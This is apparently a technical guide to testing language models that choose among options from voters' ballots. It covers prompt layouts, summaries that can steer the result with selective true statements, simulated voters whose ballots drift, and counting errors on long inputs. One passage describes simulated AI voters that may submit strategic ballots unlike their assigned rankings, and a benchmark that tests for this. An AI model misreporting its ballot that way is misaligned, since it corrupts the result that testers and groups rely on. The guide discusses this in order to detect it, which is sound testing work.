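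The three examples added 700 ratings to the prompt. Phi4 was therefore more accurate with 800 ratings, of which 100 mattered, than with those 100 alone, so the length of the prompt can't by itself explain its earlier failures. The examples may have clarified what the rule required or what an answer should look like, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Newer models may gain less from worked examples. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested such examples on two sets of mathematics problems. Older and weaker models improved, but the examples mainly helped stronger models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models, put their answers in the expected format. Part of the benefit in earlier tests arose because marking software misread correct answers in other formats. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that long worked examples made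 reasoning models worse on difficult mathematics and science questions. Neither study involved votes, and a ballot example with only an answer differs from a page of reasoning, so it is worth testing the prompt both with and without examples.

Examples can also bias the arbiter toward one voting rule when the prompt names none. Giving Profile 1 with the answer C suggests instant runoff, since plurality elects A and Borda elects B. Profile 2 with the answer B would be safer because plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland all elect B, so the example shows the arbiter how to answer without favouring any of those four rules.

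### Choosing a layout by size

The evidence supports some starting points, though not firm limits. "Entries" here means voters multiplied by options, before any grouping.

| Profile | Layout to try first |
|---|---|
| Rankings of up to four options, any number of voters | Grouped ballots, at most 24 lines |
| Other profiles, up to about 100 entries, with a rule based on totals or minimums | One list per option |
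| Other profiles, up to about 100 entries, with instant runoff, Copeland or no named rule | One entry per voter |
| Other profiles above about 100 entries, with a named rule | Let software find the winner |
| Other profiles above about 100 entries, with no named rule | Full ballots plus computed counts |

The figure of 100 comes from small models in 2025, and a current model may handle far more. A tester can check by naming a voting rule, generating profiles of the intended size and comparing the model's answers with those computed by software. If the prompt names no rule, listing the ballots by voter is more cautious, because listing them by option makes totals easy to compute and may lead the arbiter to rely on them.

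Computed counts can help even when the prompt already contains the ballots. *TableRouter* (2026) gave models the table rows that determined the answer to each of 45 questions, then added statistics computed from the same rows. Accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 93.3% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. But for an arbiter, the choice of statistics can favour a particular voting rule. Borda totals alone would strongly hint at the Borda rule, whereas first-choice counts and a pairwise tally support several rules.

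Software can also do all the counting and leave the arbiter to choose the rule. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, built such a system for groups of five people rating ten restaurants. It calculates the recommendation under each of six rules. A language model trained on people's judgements then rates each recommendation five times for fairness, satisfaction and consensus. The group receives the recommendation with the best average on whichever measure the operator has chosen.

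## Writing a prose summary

A program can turn a profile into prose by computing the tallies and inserting them into fixed sentences. A language model can instead read the ballots, or people's written comments, and write its own summary.

### Templates and model-written summaries

For Profile 1, the neighbourhood vote on a car park (A), a garden (B) and a playground (C), a template might produce this:

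> Twenty-one residents ranked three options. 8 ranked the car park first, 6 the garden and 7 the playground. The garden beats the car park 13 to 8 and the playground 14 to 7. The playground beats the car park 11 to 10.

This paragraph contains as much information as the grouped ballots, so prose can be precise. It becomes vague when the writer leaves out numbers or other facts.

When a program fills in a template, a bug will affect many summaries, but a tester can usually find it by checking a few profiles by hand. A language model may summarize one profile correctly and the next one incorrectly, so somebody has to check every summary against the ballots.

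The template also produces the same text every time from the same ballots, whereas a model may write a different summary each time. This adds to any variation in the arbiter's own decisions. A tester can separate the two effects by running the arbiter repeatedly on one saved summary, then on several new summaries of the same ballots.

The more important difference is that a template's designer chooses which facts to report before seeing any ballots, while a model chooses after reading them and may pick different kinds of fact for different groups. The designer can't tailor the facts to one group's options, but the template may still favour a voting rule. For example, a template that reports only first choices steers every group towards plurality.

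### True statements that favour different options

Profile 1 offers a true statement for and against each option:

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Car park (A) | It has the most first choices | It has the most last places |
| Garden (B) | It is nobody's last choice | It has the fewest first choices |
| Playground (C) | A majority prefers it to the car park | A majority prefers the garden to it |

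A writer can therefore make a case for any of the three without a single false sentence:

- **For the car park:** "The car park has the most first choices. The playground comes next, and the garden has the fewest."
- **For the garden:** "The garden is nobody's last choice. More than half of the residents rank the car park last, and almost half rank the playground last."
- **For the playground:** "The garden has the fewest first choices. Between the other two options, a majority prefers the playground."

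Each summary follows a voting rule. The car park summary reports a plurality count, the garden summary is based on the worst position each option gets, as in minimax rank, and the playground summary describes an instant runoff. An arbiter that reads the playground summary can sensibly answer C, but the summary omits that 14 of the 21 residents prefer the garden to the playground.

Checking each sentence against the ballots won't reveal this problem, because every sentence is true. Requiring the same statistics for every option helps. A summary that gives the number of voters who ranked the garden last must then give that number for the car park and the playground too, and one that mentions a head-to-head contest must report all three contests.

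### Words that hide the numbers

The car park leads Profile 1 with 8 first choices, the smallest number that can lead outright when 21 people choose among three options. Saying that it has "the most first choices" would also be true if all 21 had chosen it. Similarly, "a majority prefers the playground to the car park" would be true of a 21 to 0 result as well as the actual 11 to 10, which one resident could reverse.

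"Some" also obscures the size of a minority. "Some residents rank the playground last" is true when 10 residents do, almost half of the group, but it would also be true if only two did.

People and models may also attach different quantities to the same word. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed 240 people and five models pictures of 100 black squares and white circles. They asked them to describe the squares with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", then estimate what share of the shapes were squares. In all six languages tested, people typically used "most" for shares of 91–100%. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, typically used it for shares between 51% and 70%.

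A model that writes "most residents" may therefore mean a slim majority when a human reader takes it to mean nearly all of them. But the experiment involved choosing words for pictures, and people reading about a vote might interpret "most" differently.

Including or omitting "a" before "few" can change whom a reader thinks about. *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of vague quantifiers, cites earlier findings that "a few people were at the party" draws attention to those who came, and "few people" to those who stayed away. Six of the 21 residents put the garden first, and a writer could call it the favourite of "a few" or of "few". Printing the number beside the word, as in "a few residents (6 of 21)", removes most of the doubt.

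### Early systems: Polis and the Habermas Machine

On Polis, an online platform for public consultations, participants submit short comments and vote on each other's. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Small, Vendrov and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude comments and vote counts from a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude summarised them in batches and then merged the summaries. The merged summary reported "general agreement" on traffic and "more mixed" views on schools but included no numbers, although the prompt had contained them.

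Another summary stated that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". The researchers point out that this doesn't make clear which side the group was on. Summaries were more specific about positions when a version of Claude that accepts longer prompts read all the comments at once.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Habermas Machine, which writes a statement for a small group, typically of five people, to endorse. Each member writes a short opinion. One model drafts candidate statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then write critiques, and the system produces a revised statement.

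Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%. To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a program that converts text into numbers to place opinions and statements on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

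That is a good result for minorities, but the system is designed to produce a statement that people will endorse, not an accurate account of how they disagree. The system also picks the statement by a vote, so an arbiter that received only the winning statement would be working from a decision already made. Chooi and colleagues object that the voting rule, Schulze, readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority.

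### Coverage of minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise large numbers of opinions. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes life, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people in the US. A small model trained on human judgements then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary captured each opinion.

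All the models represented self-described minority opinions less well than other opinions. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models in the main test differed by 0.07 in their average score across four measures of quality.

The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. These scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, whereas randomly chosen groups differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

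Less than a tenth of the opinions in the two minority sets appeared in both, so the people who feel outnumbered are mostly not the people who make unusual arguments. Neither set corresponds to a bloc of voters, such as the eight residents who want the car park. A summary could explain those residents' arguments well and still leave the arbiter unsure whether there are three of them or eight.

### Effects of input order

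Experiments have produced mixed results on whether the order of the opinions affects the summary. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) shuffled each set of film reviews 100 times and found that the summaries varied fairly widely in how positive they were. With medical studies, a new order could reverse the summary's conclusion. But *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) found that shuffling made a significant difference to summary quality on only one dataset, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect.

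*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one in favour, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders. The summary was closer in meaning to the first article than to the other two, whichever article came first.

The results may differ partly because the experiments measured different things. A new order could make a summary represent one side better and the other worse while its average quality stays the same. Average quality is therefore the wrong measure for testing whether order could change the arbiter's choice. It is better to shuffle the ballots or comments, generate new summaries and check which facts each one includes.

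### Invented consensus

Models can also smooth over disagreement. Small and colleagues asked Claude to turn its summary of the Bowling Green consultation into statements that everyone might accept. One included the words "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". No participant voted on that statement, and it is too general to help a group choose between specific options, such as a car park and a garden.

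*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps to combine opinions before writing the summary. The summaries were of film reviews, and critics openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. In one version, a model read the reviews and combined them while writing. In the other, a model first recorded each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing. Software then found the overall description that disagreed least with all the critics, and the model only had to put that description into words.

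GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they preserved disagreements between critics:

| Model | Model combines the reviews | Software combines the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The LLaMA models improved hugely with the software, but their original summaries were often incomplete or unusable, so the scores reflect more than whether the summaries hid disagreement. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, did worse with the software. One possible reason is that the software's single compromise for each film removed some of the disagreement before GPT-5 began to write.

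The scores also depend on a model's judgment, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that no general-purpose model's ratings of summaries correlated above 0.4 with human ratings. But Aghaebe and colleagues read the summaries of 50 films themselves and saw broadly the same pattern.

The case for using software is stronger with ballots than with reviews. Software can count ballots exactly, without a model interpreting each one, and it can pass on the full tallies instead of a compromise. The model then only has to put the tallies into words.

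If the input consists of comments, another option is to quote some of them instead of rewriting them all. Quoting avoids distortion by rewording, but it still requires a rule for choosing the comments. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares methods for selecting a representative set. One common standard of fairness, justified representation, may be too weak. If seven comments are to be selected, two very popular ones might be enough to meet the standard, and the other five could then be any comments.

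### The reconstruction check

A good way to check a summary is to ask a second reader who hasn't seen the ballots to work out the tallies from it. Small and colleagues suggested a version of this test for Polis, in which a good summary should let readers predict how each participant voted on each comment.

For Profile 1, the reader would receive the summary and the number of voters, then try to give the three first-choice counts and the three head-to-head results. The reader must be allowed to answer "cannot tell" so that they don't have to guess.

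According to the garden summary above, the garden is nobody's last choice, more than half of the residents rank the car park last and almost half rank the playground last. All of this would also be true of a group with ten ABC ballots and eleven CBA ballots, where nobody puts the garden first and the playground wins under plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland. A careful reader who is asked about first choices should therefore answer "cannot tell", which shows the tester that the summary lacks this information.

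A related experiment suggests that some failures will come from the model that reads the summary. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compressed people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers into short lists of written principles. A model then used the principles to predict other choices from the same data. It was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

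Software that instead counted one vote per principle was right 60.7% of the time, and the two methods agreed on only 73% of the choices. Different models applying the same principle agreed on the preferred answer 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Recovering a count from a paragraph should be easier than predicting new choices, but a tester should still use at least two readers and run each more than once.

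The tester also has to decide how to score the reconstruction. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) consider a similar question for software that predicts missing votes in public consultations. Their dataset has over 90,000 participants and about a million votes, or roughly 11 each. They argue for judging the predictions by whether they preserve the overall pattern of consensus, conflict and minority support, as well as by accuracy on individual votes.

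The same applies to a small group. A reader who correctly reconstructs 20 of the 21 ballots in Profile 1 is 95% accurate, but the one wrong ballot can change the instant-runoff winner. The tester should therefore compute the winner under each rule from the reconstructed tallies and compare it with the real winner.

### How far the arbiter's answer moves

A summary can pass the reconstruction check and still steer the arbiter through its emphasis. To measure this, a tester can write several true summaries of one profile, have software check every number, and run the arbiter perhaps 20 times on each.

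Some of the summaries should state the same facts in different words or in a different order. If the arbiter's choices vary more between these summaries than between repeated runs of one summary, the wording or order is affecting them. Suppose the arbiter picks the garden in 18 of 20 runs with one wording and in 6 of 20 with another, while two sets of 20 runs on the same text differ by only one or two picks. The tester could then be fairly confident that the wording matters.

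Other summaries should select different facts, as the three arguments for A, B and C do. If the arbiter's answer changes between these summaries, the change measures how much power the summary's writer has over the result, and isn't evidence that the arbiter is faulty.

The test is worth repeating on Profile 2, where plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland all elect B. The sentence "A majority prefers the playground to the car park" is also true there, by the same 11 to 10. If the arbiter chooses the playground because of that sentence, the summary has led it to an option that none of the four rules elects.

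### What prose can add to rankings

Rankings leave out reasons, conditions and strength of feeling, which a sentence can express. Suppose the four residents with BCA ballots prefer the playground to the car park only if the council fences it off from the road. Without a fence, their ballots become BAC. In the instant runoff, all six of the garden's ballots then pass to the car park, which beats the playground 14 to 7 instead of losing 11 to 10. An arbiter given this condition can check whether there is money for a fence.

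Tessler and colleagues provide some evidence that written comments contain useful information. In an experiment with 245 people, all participants critiqued a first statement, but only one version of the Habermas Machine received the critiques before revising it. The groups ranked revisions made with the critiques higher than those made without them. The experiment didn't test whether rankings alone would have worked as well.

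A prose summary can also give more weight to people who write well, while a ballot counts the same however hesitantly the voter would have explained it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that summaries tend to overlook people who feel they are in a minority, partly because they express themselves with less confidence.

A sensible compromise is to give the arbiter computed counts for the preferences and use prose for the reasons and conditions, with the number of people behind each. The arbiter can learn which preferences might change, and how many, from "Four residents would accept the playground only with a fence" but not from "Some residents have safety concerns."

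## Using simulated people in place of ballots

Researchers call a description of a simulated person, such as Ruth the shopkeeper or Dev the parent, a *persona*. "Simulated voters" can mean any of three designs, which differ in who decides what the ballots contain:

| Design | Example | When the tester knows the profile |
|---|---|---|
| A description with a ballot attached | "Ruth, 61, runs a shop beside the lot. Her ballot is A > B > C." | Before the test |
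| A model that plays the person and votes | "You are Ruth, 61. You run a shop beside the lot. Rank the three options." | After the model has voted |
| Simulated people who argue first | Ruth, Dev and the others discuss the lot, and the arbiter reads the discussion | Possibly never |

With attached ballots, the tester can give 21 characters the rankings in Profile 1 and work out the winner under each rule in advance. If a model plays the characters and votes, the profile consists of its guesses about their rankings, which may change on the next run. A discussion can also change people's rankings, so the profiles before and after it may differ, and the arbiter may not see either one written down.

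A prompt that describes Ruth and Dev but gives no ballots is a version of the second design. The arbiter has to guess their rankings, and nobody can check its guesses unless it writes them out.

A tester who wants a model to do the voting can still fix the profile before the arbiter sees it. The tester saves the model's ballots, computes the winners, and then gives the arbiter the descriptions with the saved ballots attached. This way the tester knows what the ballots are, though they may be poor guesses about real residents.

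### How well models fill in people's ballots

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared 180 students in Zurich with voters simulated by GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2. Everyone voted on how to spend a city budget on 24 projects. The researchers measured the overlap between each simulated ballot and the matching student's by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one. Adding a persona based on the student's stated interests raised the overlap from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.14 to 0.21 for LLaMA-2.

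The personas also made GPT-4 too predictable. The students gave only about half of their votes to their own district and favourite type of project, whereas GPT-4's votes followed the interests in the description more closely. A model playing Ruth may likewise vote for the car park just because she is a shopkeeper. The order and numbering of the projects also affected the models' votes. When the list was reversed, LLaMA-2's overall ranking had a slight negative correlation with its original ranking.

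Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tried to predict people's choices between pairs of policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Their data contained 8,719 choices by 267 people. They trained six models on the choices of half the participants, showing each pair in both orders to offset order bias, and tested them on the other half. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.68% of the choices correctly. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without.

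An accuracy of 77% per pair is not enough to reconstruct a profile. A ranking of three options involves three pairs, so if the errors were independent, the model would get all three right for about 45% of voters, or nine or ten of the 21 in Profile 1. The model also makes more errors for some groups than for others, so adding voters would not make the errors cancel out.

Later studies with newer models have found similar problems. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. With GPT-6-sol, the share of personas choosing a given answer differed from the survey result by an average of 29 percentage points within each demographic group. In 110 comparisons where one group favoured a position more than another in the real survey, the personas differed in the same direction 49 times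 and in the opposite direction 51 times.

The average error fell from 41 points with no persona to 30 with personas described only by age, sex, education and region, but full life stories did no better, at 31. The personas were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, two personas with the same four characteristics picked an identical pair of answers 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people.

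Models do better when the prompt includes what the person wants. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German voters and recommended a party to each. Its recommendation matched the choice of a formula based on expert ratings of the parties for just under 70% of them. The study tested voting advice, and the formula's choice may differ from the voter's own. But the result suggests that a tester who knows people's preferences should put them in the prompt, and a ballot is the most direct way to do so.

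### AI voters and proportional rules

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, examined what happens to the result of an election when models cast the ballots. The study appeared in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026 and covers 363 simulated elections, based on three sources:

| Source | Human voters | Options | Simulated elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 | About 17,010 | 2 | 21 |
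| Survey before a city budget vote in Aarau, Switzerland | 3,314 | 5 | 207 |
| The Aarau vote itself | 505 | 33 | 135 |

Six language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, simulated the voters, and a neural network trained to predict ballots served as a benchmark. The prompts described each person by details such as age, political interests and the types of project they favoured. The researchers counted how many of the head-to-head preferences on each person's real ballot also appeared on the simulated one.

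On average, the match was 84.5% in the US elections, 28.0% in the survey and 5.7% in the Aarau vote. Part of this drop is expected, because a random pick is right half the time with two options and 3% of the time with 33. Leaving people's project preferences out of the prompt reduced the match by 18.1%, more than leaving out any other kind of information.

The models were also less consistent than people across ballot types. A voter might choose one project, approve several, score each one or divide ten points among them. Human ballots agreed with each other 97.1% of the time across these types, compared with 71% to 76% for four of the language models. The human figure is somewhat inflated, however, because people in the Aarau vote only divided points, and the researchers derived the other ballots from those points. Llama3-8B had the highest figure of the four models partly because it kept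 choosing from a small set of projects.

The winning projects chosen by human and simulated voters matched much better than the individual ballots did, especially under proportional rules. One such rule, *equal shares*, divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each person's share only on projects they voted for. A project wins if its supporters' shares cover its cost. The more common *utilitarian greedy* rule funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. Under equal shares and another proportional rule, Phragmén's, the match between winners averaged 69.9%, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

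Majumdar and colleagues attribute this to project costs. A cheap project needs few supporters under equal shares, so it can still win when many ballots change. Equal shares also elects more projects, which makes agreement easier. When they counted only as many equal-shares winners as the greedy rule elected, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

An arbiter choosing between a car park, a garden and a playground doesn't have this protection, because it picks only one winner and there is no set of cheaper projects that can stay the same when the ballots change. The Aarau result is a good reason to use a proportional rule when dividing a budget, but it does not show that simulated ballots are safe for choosing a single option.

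### Simulated people who argue first

Opinions can also shift when the simulated people debate. Jang and colleagues formed groups of six agents, three on each side of a policy question, and had each agent speak once per round for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. When the researchers repeated the exercise but showed each agent only its own earlier turns, the final balance of opinion was almost the same for five of the six models tested. Much of the movement therefore did not depend on hearing other agents' arguments.

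Even without discussion, agents changed 16% of their answers when the researchers asked the same question again, with a range of 5% to 30% across models. At 16%, about three of Profile 1's 21 voters would change their ballots. But these agents had picked their own answers, and an explicitly assigned ballot should be more stable. Restating an agent's position in one line made the agent much less likely to change sides.

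The researchers also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed before a South Korean public deliberation on two nuclear reactors in 2017. In the real panel, support for resuming construction among those who chose a side barely changed during the final three-day session, from 59.3% to 59.2%. The simulated discussions changed it by up to 18 percentage points, and with all six models they ended with a majority against resuming. Telling the agents their respondents' original answers brought the results closer to the real ones, mostly because the agents took the side they were told to take.

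*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports a small pilot study in which personas greatly increased the range of views before a discussion. After the discussion, the agents agreed more about how to weigh the reasons, but no more about which options they preferred. Discussion may still be useful for finding arguments, which an arbiter can read alongside a fixed set of ballots.

### Strategic ballots

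A simulated voter may also submit a ballot that differs from its actual ranking to get a better result. Every rule with three or more possible winners makes this possible for some combinations of voters' rankings, unless the rule leaves the decision to one voter or to chance.

The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues tests whether a language model finds ballots that elect an option it ranks above the one that would win if it voted honestly. Each election has five voters and three to five options. The model receives its own ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break order. Software tries every ballot the model could submit and records which ones achieve a better result by the model's ranking. Such a ballot exists in exactly half of the 600 elections, which cover plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland.

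In the plurality example, one voter ranks the options ABC, another ranks them BCA, and the model ranks them CBA. If the model votes honestly, the three options tie and A wins under the tie-break order. If the model puts B first instead, B wins by two votes to one, and the model avoids its last choice, A.

The prompt has four versions: a request for an honest ballot, an instruction to get the best winner the model can, a statement that honesty matters in collective decisions, and a description of the model as a voting expert. The paper describes the test and gives baselines, but reports no results from language models. A voter choosing ballots at random would improve the result in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible, so a model with a similar score may not be reasoning strategically.

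Evidence from related tasks suggests that models are often honest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied systems that match people with places, such as pupils with schools. Under two comparable systems, language models reported their real preferences substantially more often than human participants did. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), models giving advice generally revealed what they knew, and models that reason at length could produce a vaguer, strategic message when told what form it took. But honesty led to higher payoffs in that game, so the result provides little evidence about elections in which a false ballot would help.

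A simulated voter's attempt to vote strategically harms a test as much when it fails as when it succeeds, because either can change the profile. The simplest precaution is not to tell the simulated voters the rule or the other ballots, since they can state a ranking without knowing either.

### Two changed ballots in Profile 1

*Ballot drift* occurs when a simulated person's ballot stops matching the one the tester assigned. Suppose a model plays all 21 residents, and the tester gives each one a ranking from Profile 1. The eight residents with ABC ballots include a retired gardener and a nurse who cycles to work. The model decides that both would put the garden first and submits BAC for them.

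| | Assigned ballots | Submitted ballots |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 8 | 6 |
| BAC | 2 | 4 |
| BCA | 4 | 4 |
| CBA | 7 | 7 |
| Plurality winner | A, with 8 | B, with 8 |
| Instant-runoff winner | C, by 11 to 10 | B, by 14 to 7 |
| Borda winner | B, with 27 points | B, with 29 points |
| Copeland winner | B | B |

In the new instant runoff, the car park has the fewest first choices and drops out. Its six ballots pass to the garden, which beats the playground easily.

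Nineteen of the 21 ballots are still correct, but the conflict profile has become an agreement profile. If the tester tells the arbiter to use instant runoff, it should now answer B, but a tester who checks that answer against the assigned ballots would expect C and wrongly record a counting error. If the prompt names no rule, the tester might conclude from B that the arbiter uses Borda or head-to-head majorities, even though plurality and instant runoff also elect B.

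The same two changes could be strategic. Both residents rank the playground last, and under instant runoff their honest ballots help to elect it. Putting the garden first gets them their second choice instead. The tester can't tell from the submitted ballots alone whether the model was following a stereotype or voting strategically, but can run the vote again without mentioning the rule or the other residents' ballots. If the two residents return to ABC, strategy becomes the more likely explanation.

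### Checks for ballot drift

The most direct check is to ask each simulated person to restate its full ranking just before the arbiter decides, then have software compare each restated ranking with that person's assigned ballot. Comparing only the totals would miss some drift, because they would stay the same if one BAC voter and one BCA voter exchanged rankings. When the arbiter reads descriptions with ballots attached, no model is playing the residents, so the arbiter should copy out each ranking itself.

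If there is a discussion, the tester should ask the simulated person to restate its ranking more than once. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating long conversations, measures drift by asking a persona the same questions before the conversation and at set points during it. The tester should ask in a separate copy of the conversation, as in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, so that the answers stay out of the discussion. Restating its ranking in the discussion itself might make the person stick to it, which would hide the drift the tester is trying to measure.

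The next check changes each person's age, job and name but keeps the ballot fixed. Some of the new descriptions should clash with the ballot, for example by describing a parent without a car who ranks the car park first, because a model that relies on stereotypes is most likely to depart from the ballot in such cases. The tester can also swap the descriptions of two people with opposite rankings, so that the group has the same descriptions and ballots but in different pairs.

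Finally, the tester should give the arbiter the ballots without descriptions, using the same instructions. The tester should run both versions several times to compare any difference with the repeat rate.

| Restated rankings | Arbiter's answer compared with bare ballots | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|
| All match | Same | Whether the answer also holds with clashing descriptions |
| All match | Different | Whether the arbiter weighed people by their descriptions or miscounted in the longer prompt |
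| Some differ | Same | Whether the changed ballots still have the same winner under each rule |
| Some differ | Different | Which winners the restated rankings produce |

Naming a rule in both versions makes the second row easier to interpret. If an arbiter applies instant runoff correctly to the bare ballots but gives a different answer when told that Ruth owns a shop, it has made an error, because instant runoff uses only the rankings. If the prompt names no rule, giving Ruth more weight because her business depends on the lot may be defensible. A group that wants every ballot to count equally should say so in the prompt.

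## Measuring counting errors as profiles grow

An arbiter that applies a named rule to a list of ballots has to read each ballot, add up the votes and work out the winner. If it names the wrong winner, the tester can't tell which step failed. A right answer is also weak evidence, because an arbiter guessing among three options will be right a third of the time. It is far more informative to ask separate questions about each step on the same profile.

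### Five tests on the same ballots

Suppose that a prompt lists the 21 ballots of Profile 1 in random order, and that Voter 12 has the ballot BCA. The tester can then ask for five things:

| Test | What the tester asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Voter 12's ballot | B > C > A |
| First choices | The number of first choices for each option | A 8, B 6, C 7 |
| Pairwise tally | How many voters prefer each option to each of the others | B over A 13–8, B over C 14–7, C over A 11–10 |
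| Rule from ballots | The instant-runoff winner | C |
| Rule from tallies | The instant-runoff winner, given the correct first-choice counts and pairwise tally instead of the ballots | C |

The tester should ask each question in a new conversation so that the arbiter can't reuse an earlier answer. The tester should also turn off any tool that runs code, because the test is meant to measure the arbiter's own counting.

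The copying test works better with several ballots from different parts of the list, since one ballot is a small sample. An arbiter that fails the test can't reliably find or reproduce a ballot, so its counts are suspect too. If the arbiter copies ballots correctly but miscounts first choices, it is adding incorrectly. The pairwise tally also requires comparing two positions on every ballot, so an arbiter that gets only this tally wrong is probably making mistakes in those comparisons.

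Giving the arbiter correct tallies removes the need to count. If it still names the wrong winner, it either doesn't know the rule or can't follow its steps. If it succeeds with the tallies but fails with the ballots, counting is the likely cause. For an instant runoff with four or more options, the tester has to supply first-choice counts for every set of options that might remain, or use Borda or Copeland instead.

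A wrong count doesn't always produce a wrong winner. An arbiter that finds 9, 5 and 7 first choices in Profile 1 will still eliminate B, and may still reach the right result. The tester should therefore score the tallies and the winner separately. The tester can also check that the first-choice counts add up to 21, and that the two sides of each head-to-head contest do too. A reported 12 to 10 win for C over A fails this check because it adds up to 22.

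To see how errors grow, the tester can repeat all five tests on new random profiles with more voters, and separately on profiles with more options.

### Misread ballots in larger groups

One simple theory is that the arbiter misreads a fixed share of ballots. If it has a 1% chance of misreading each ballot, independently of the others, it will read all 21 ballots correctly 81% of the time. With 210 ballots, that falls to 12%.

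But these errors would rarely change the winner. If 210 voters are divided in the same proportions as Profile 1, C wins the instant runoff by 110 to 100. The arbiter would misread about two ballots, and it would take at least five, all misread in the same direction, to produce a tie. On this theory, the winner should be easier to identify in a larger group with the same proportions, although an exact tally would be harder to get. Research on long inputs suggests that something else goes wrong as well.

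### The Oolong benchmark

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025; results revised in 2026) measures how well models count and compare many small items in a long prompt. Its synthetic half uses ten existing datasets of short labelled texts, such as messages marked as spam or not spam. The researchers removed the texts that GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick both mislabelled, at most 0.635% of any dataset. They then gave each text a date and a user number and joined the texts into prompts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, doubling the length each time.

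The prompt doesn't include the labels, so the model has to classify the texts before it can count them. The mix of labels also varies, so that a model can't answer from its knowledge of how common spam usually is. Each length has 400 test questions, some about simple counts or the most common label and others about particular users or changes over time.

Most answers must match exactly, but a numerical answer earns partial credit of 0.75 raised to the power of its error. A count off by one scores 0.75, and one off by two scores 0.5625. This scoring is lenient for an election, where one misread ballot can reverse an 11 to 10 result.

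The table shows scores for some of the models, in percent, with prompt lengths in thousands of tokens (K):

| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

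Of the 15 models with a score at 128K, only Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 50%. Average text length in the ten datasets ranges from 39 to 376 tokens, so if each text is a ballot, a prompt of 8K tokens holds roughly 20 to 200 ballots and one of 128K holds roughly 330 to 3,200. Profile 1 would be at the short end of these prompt lengths, and the worst scores matter only for electorates of hundreds or thousands.

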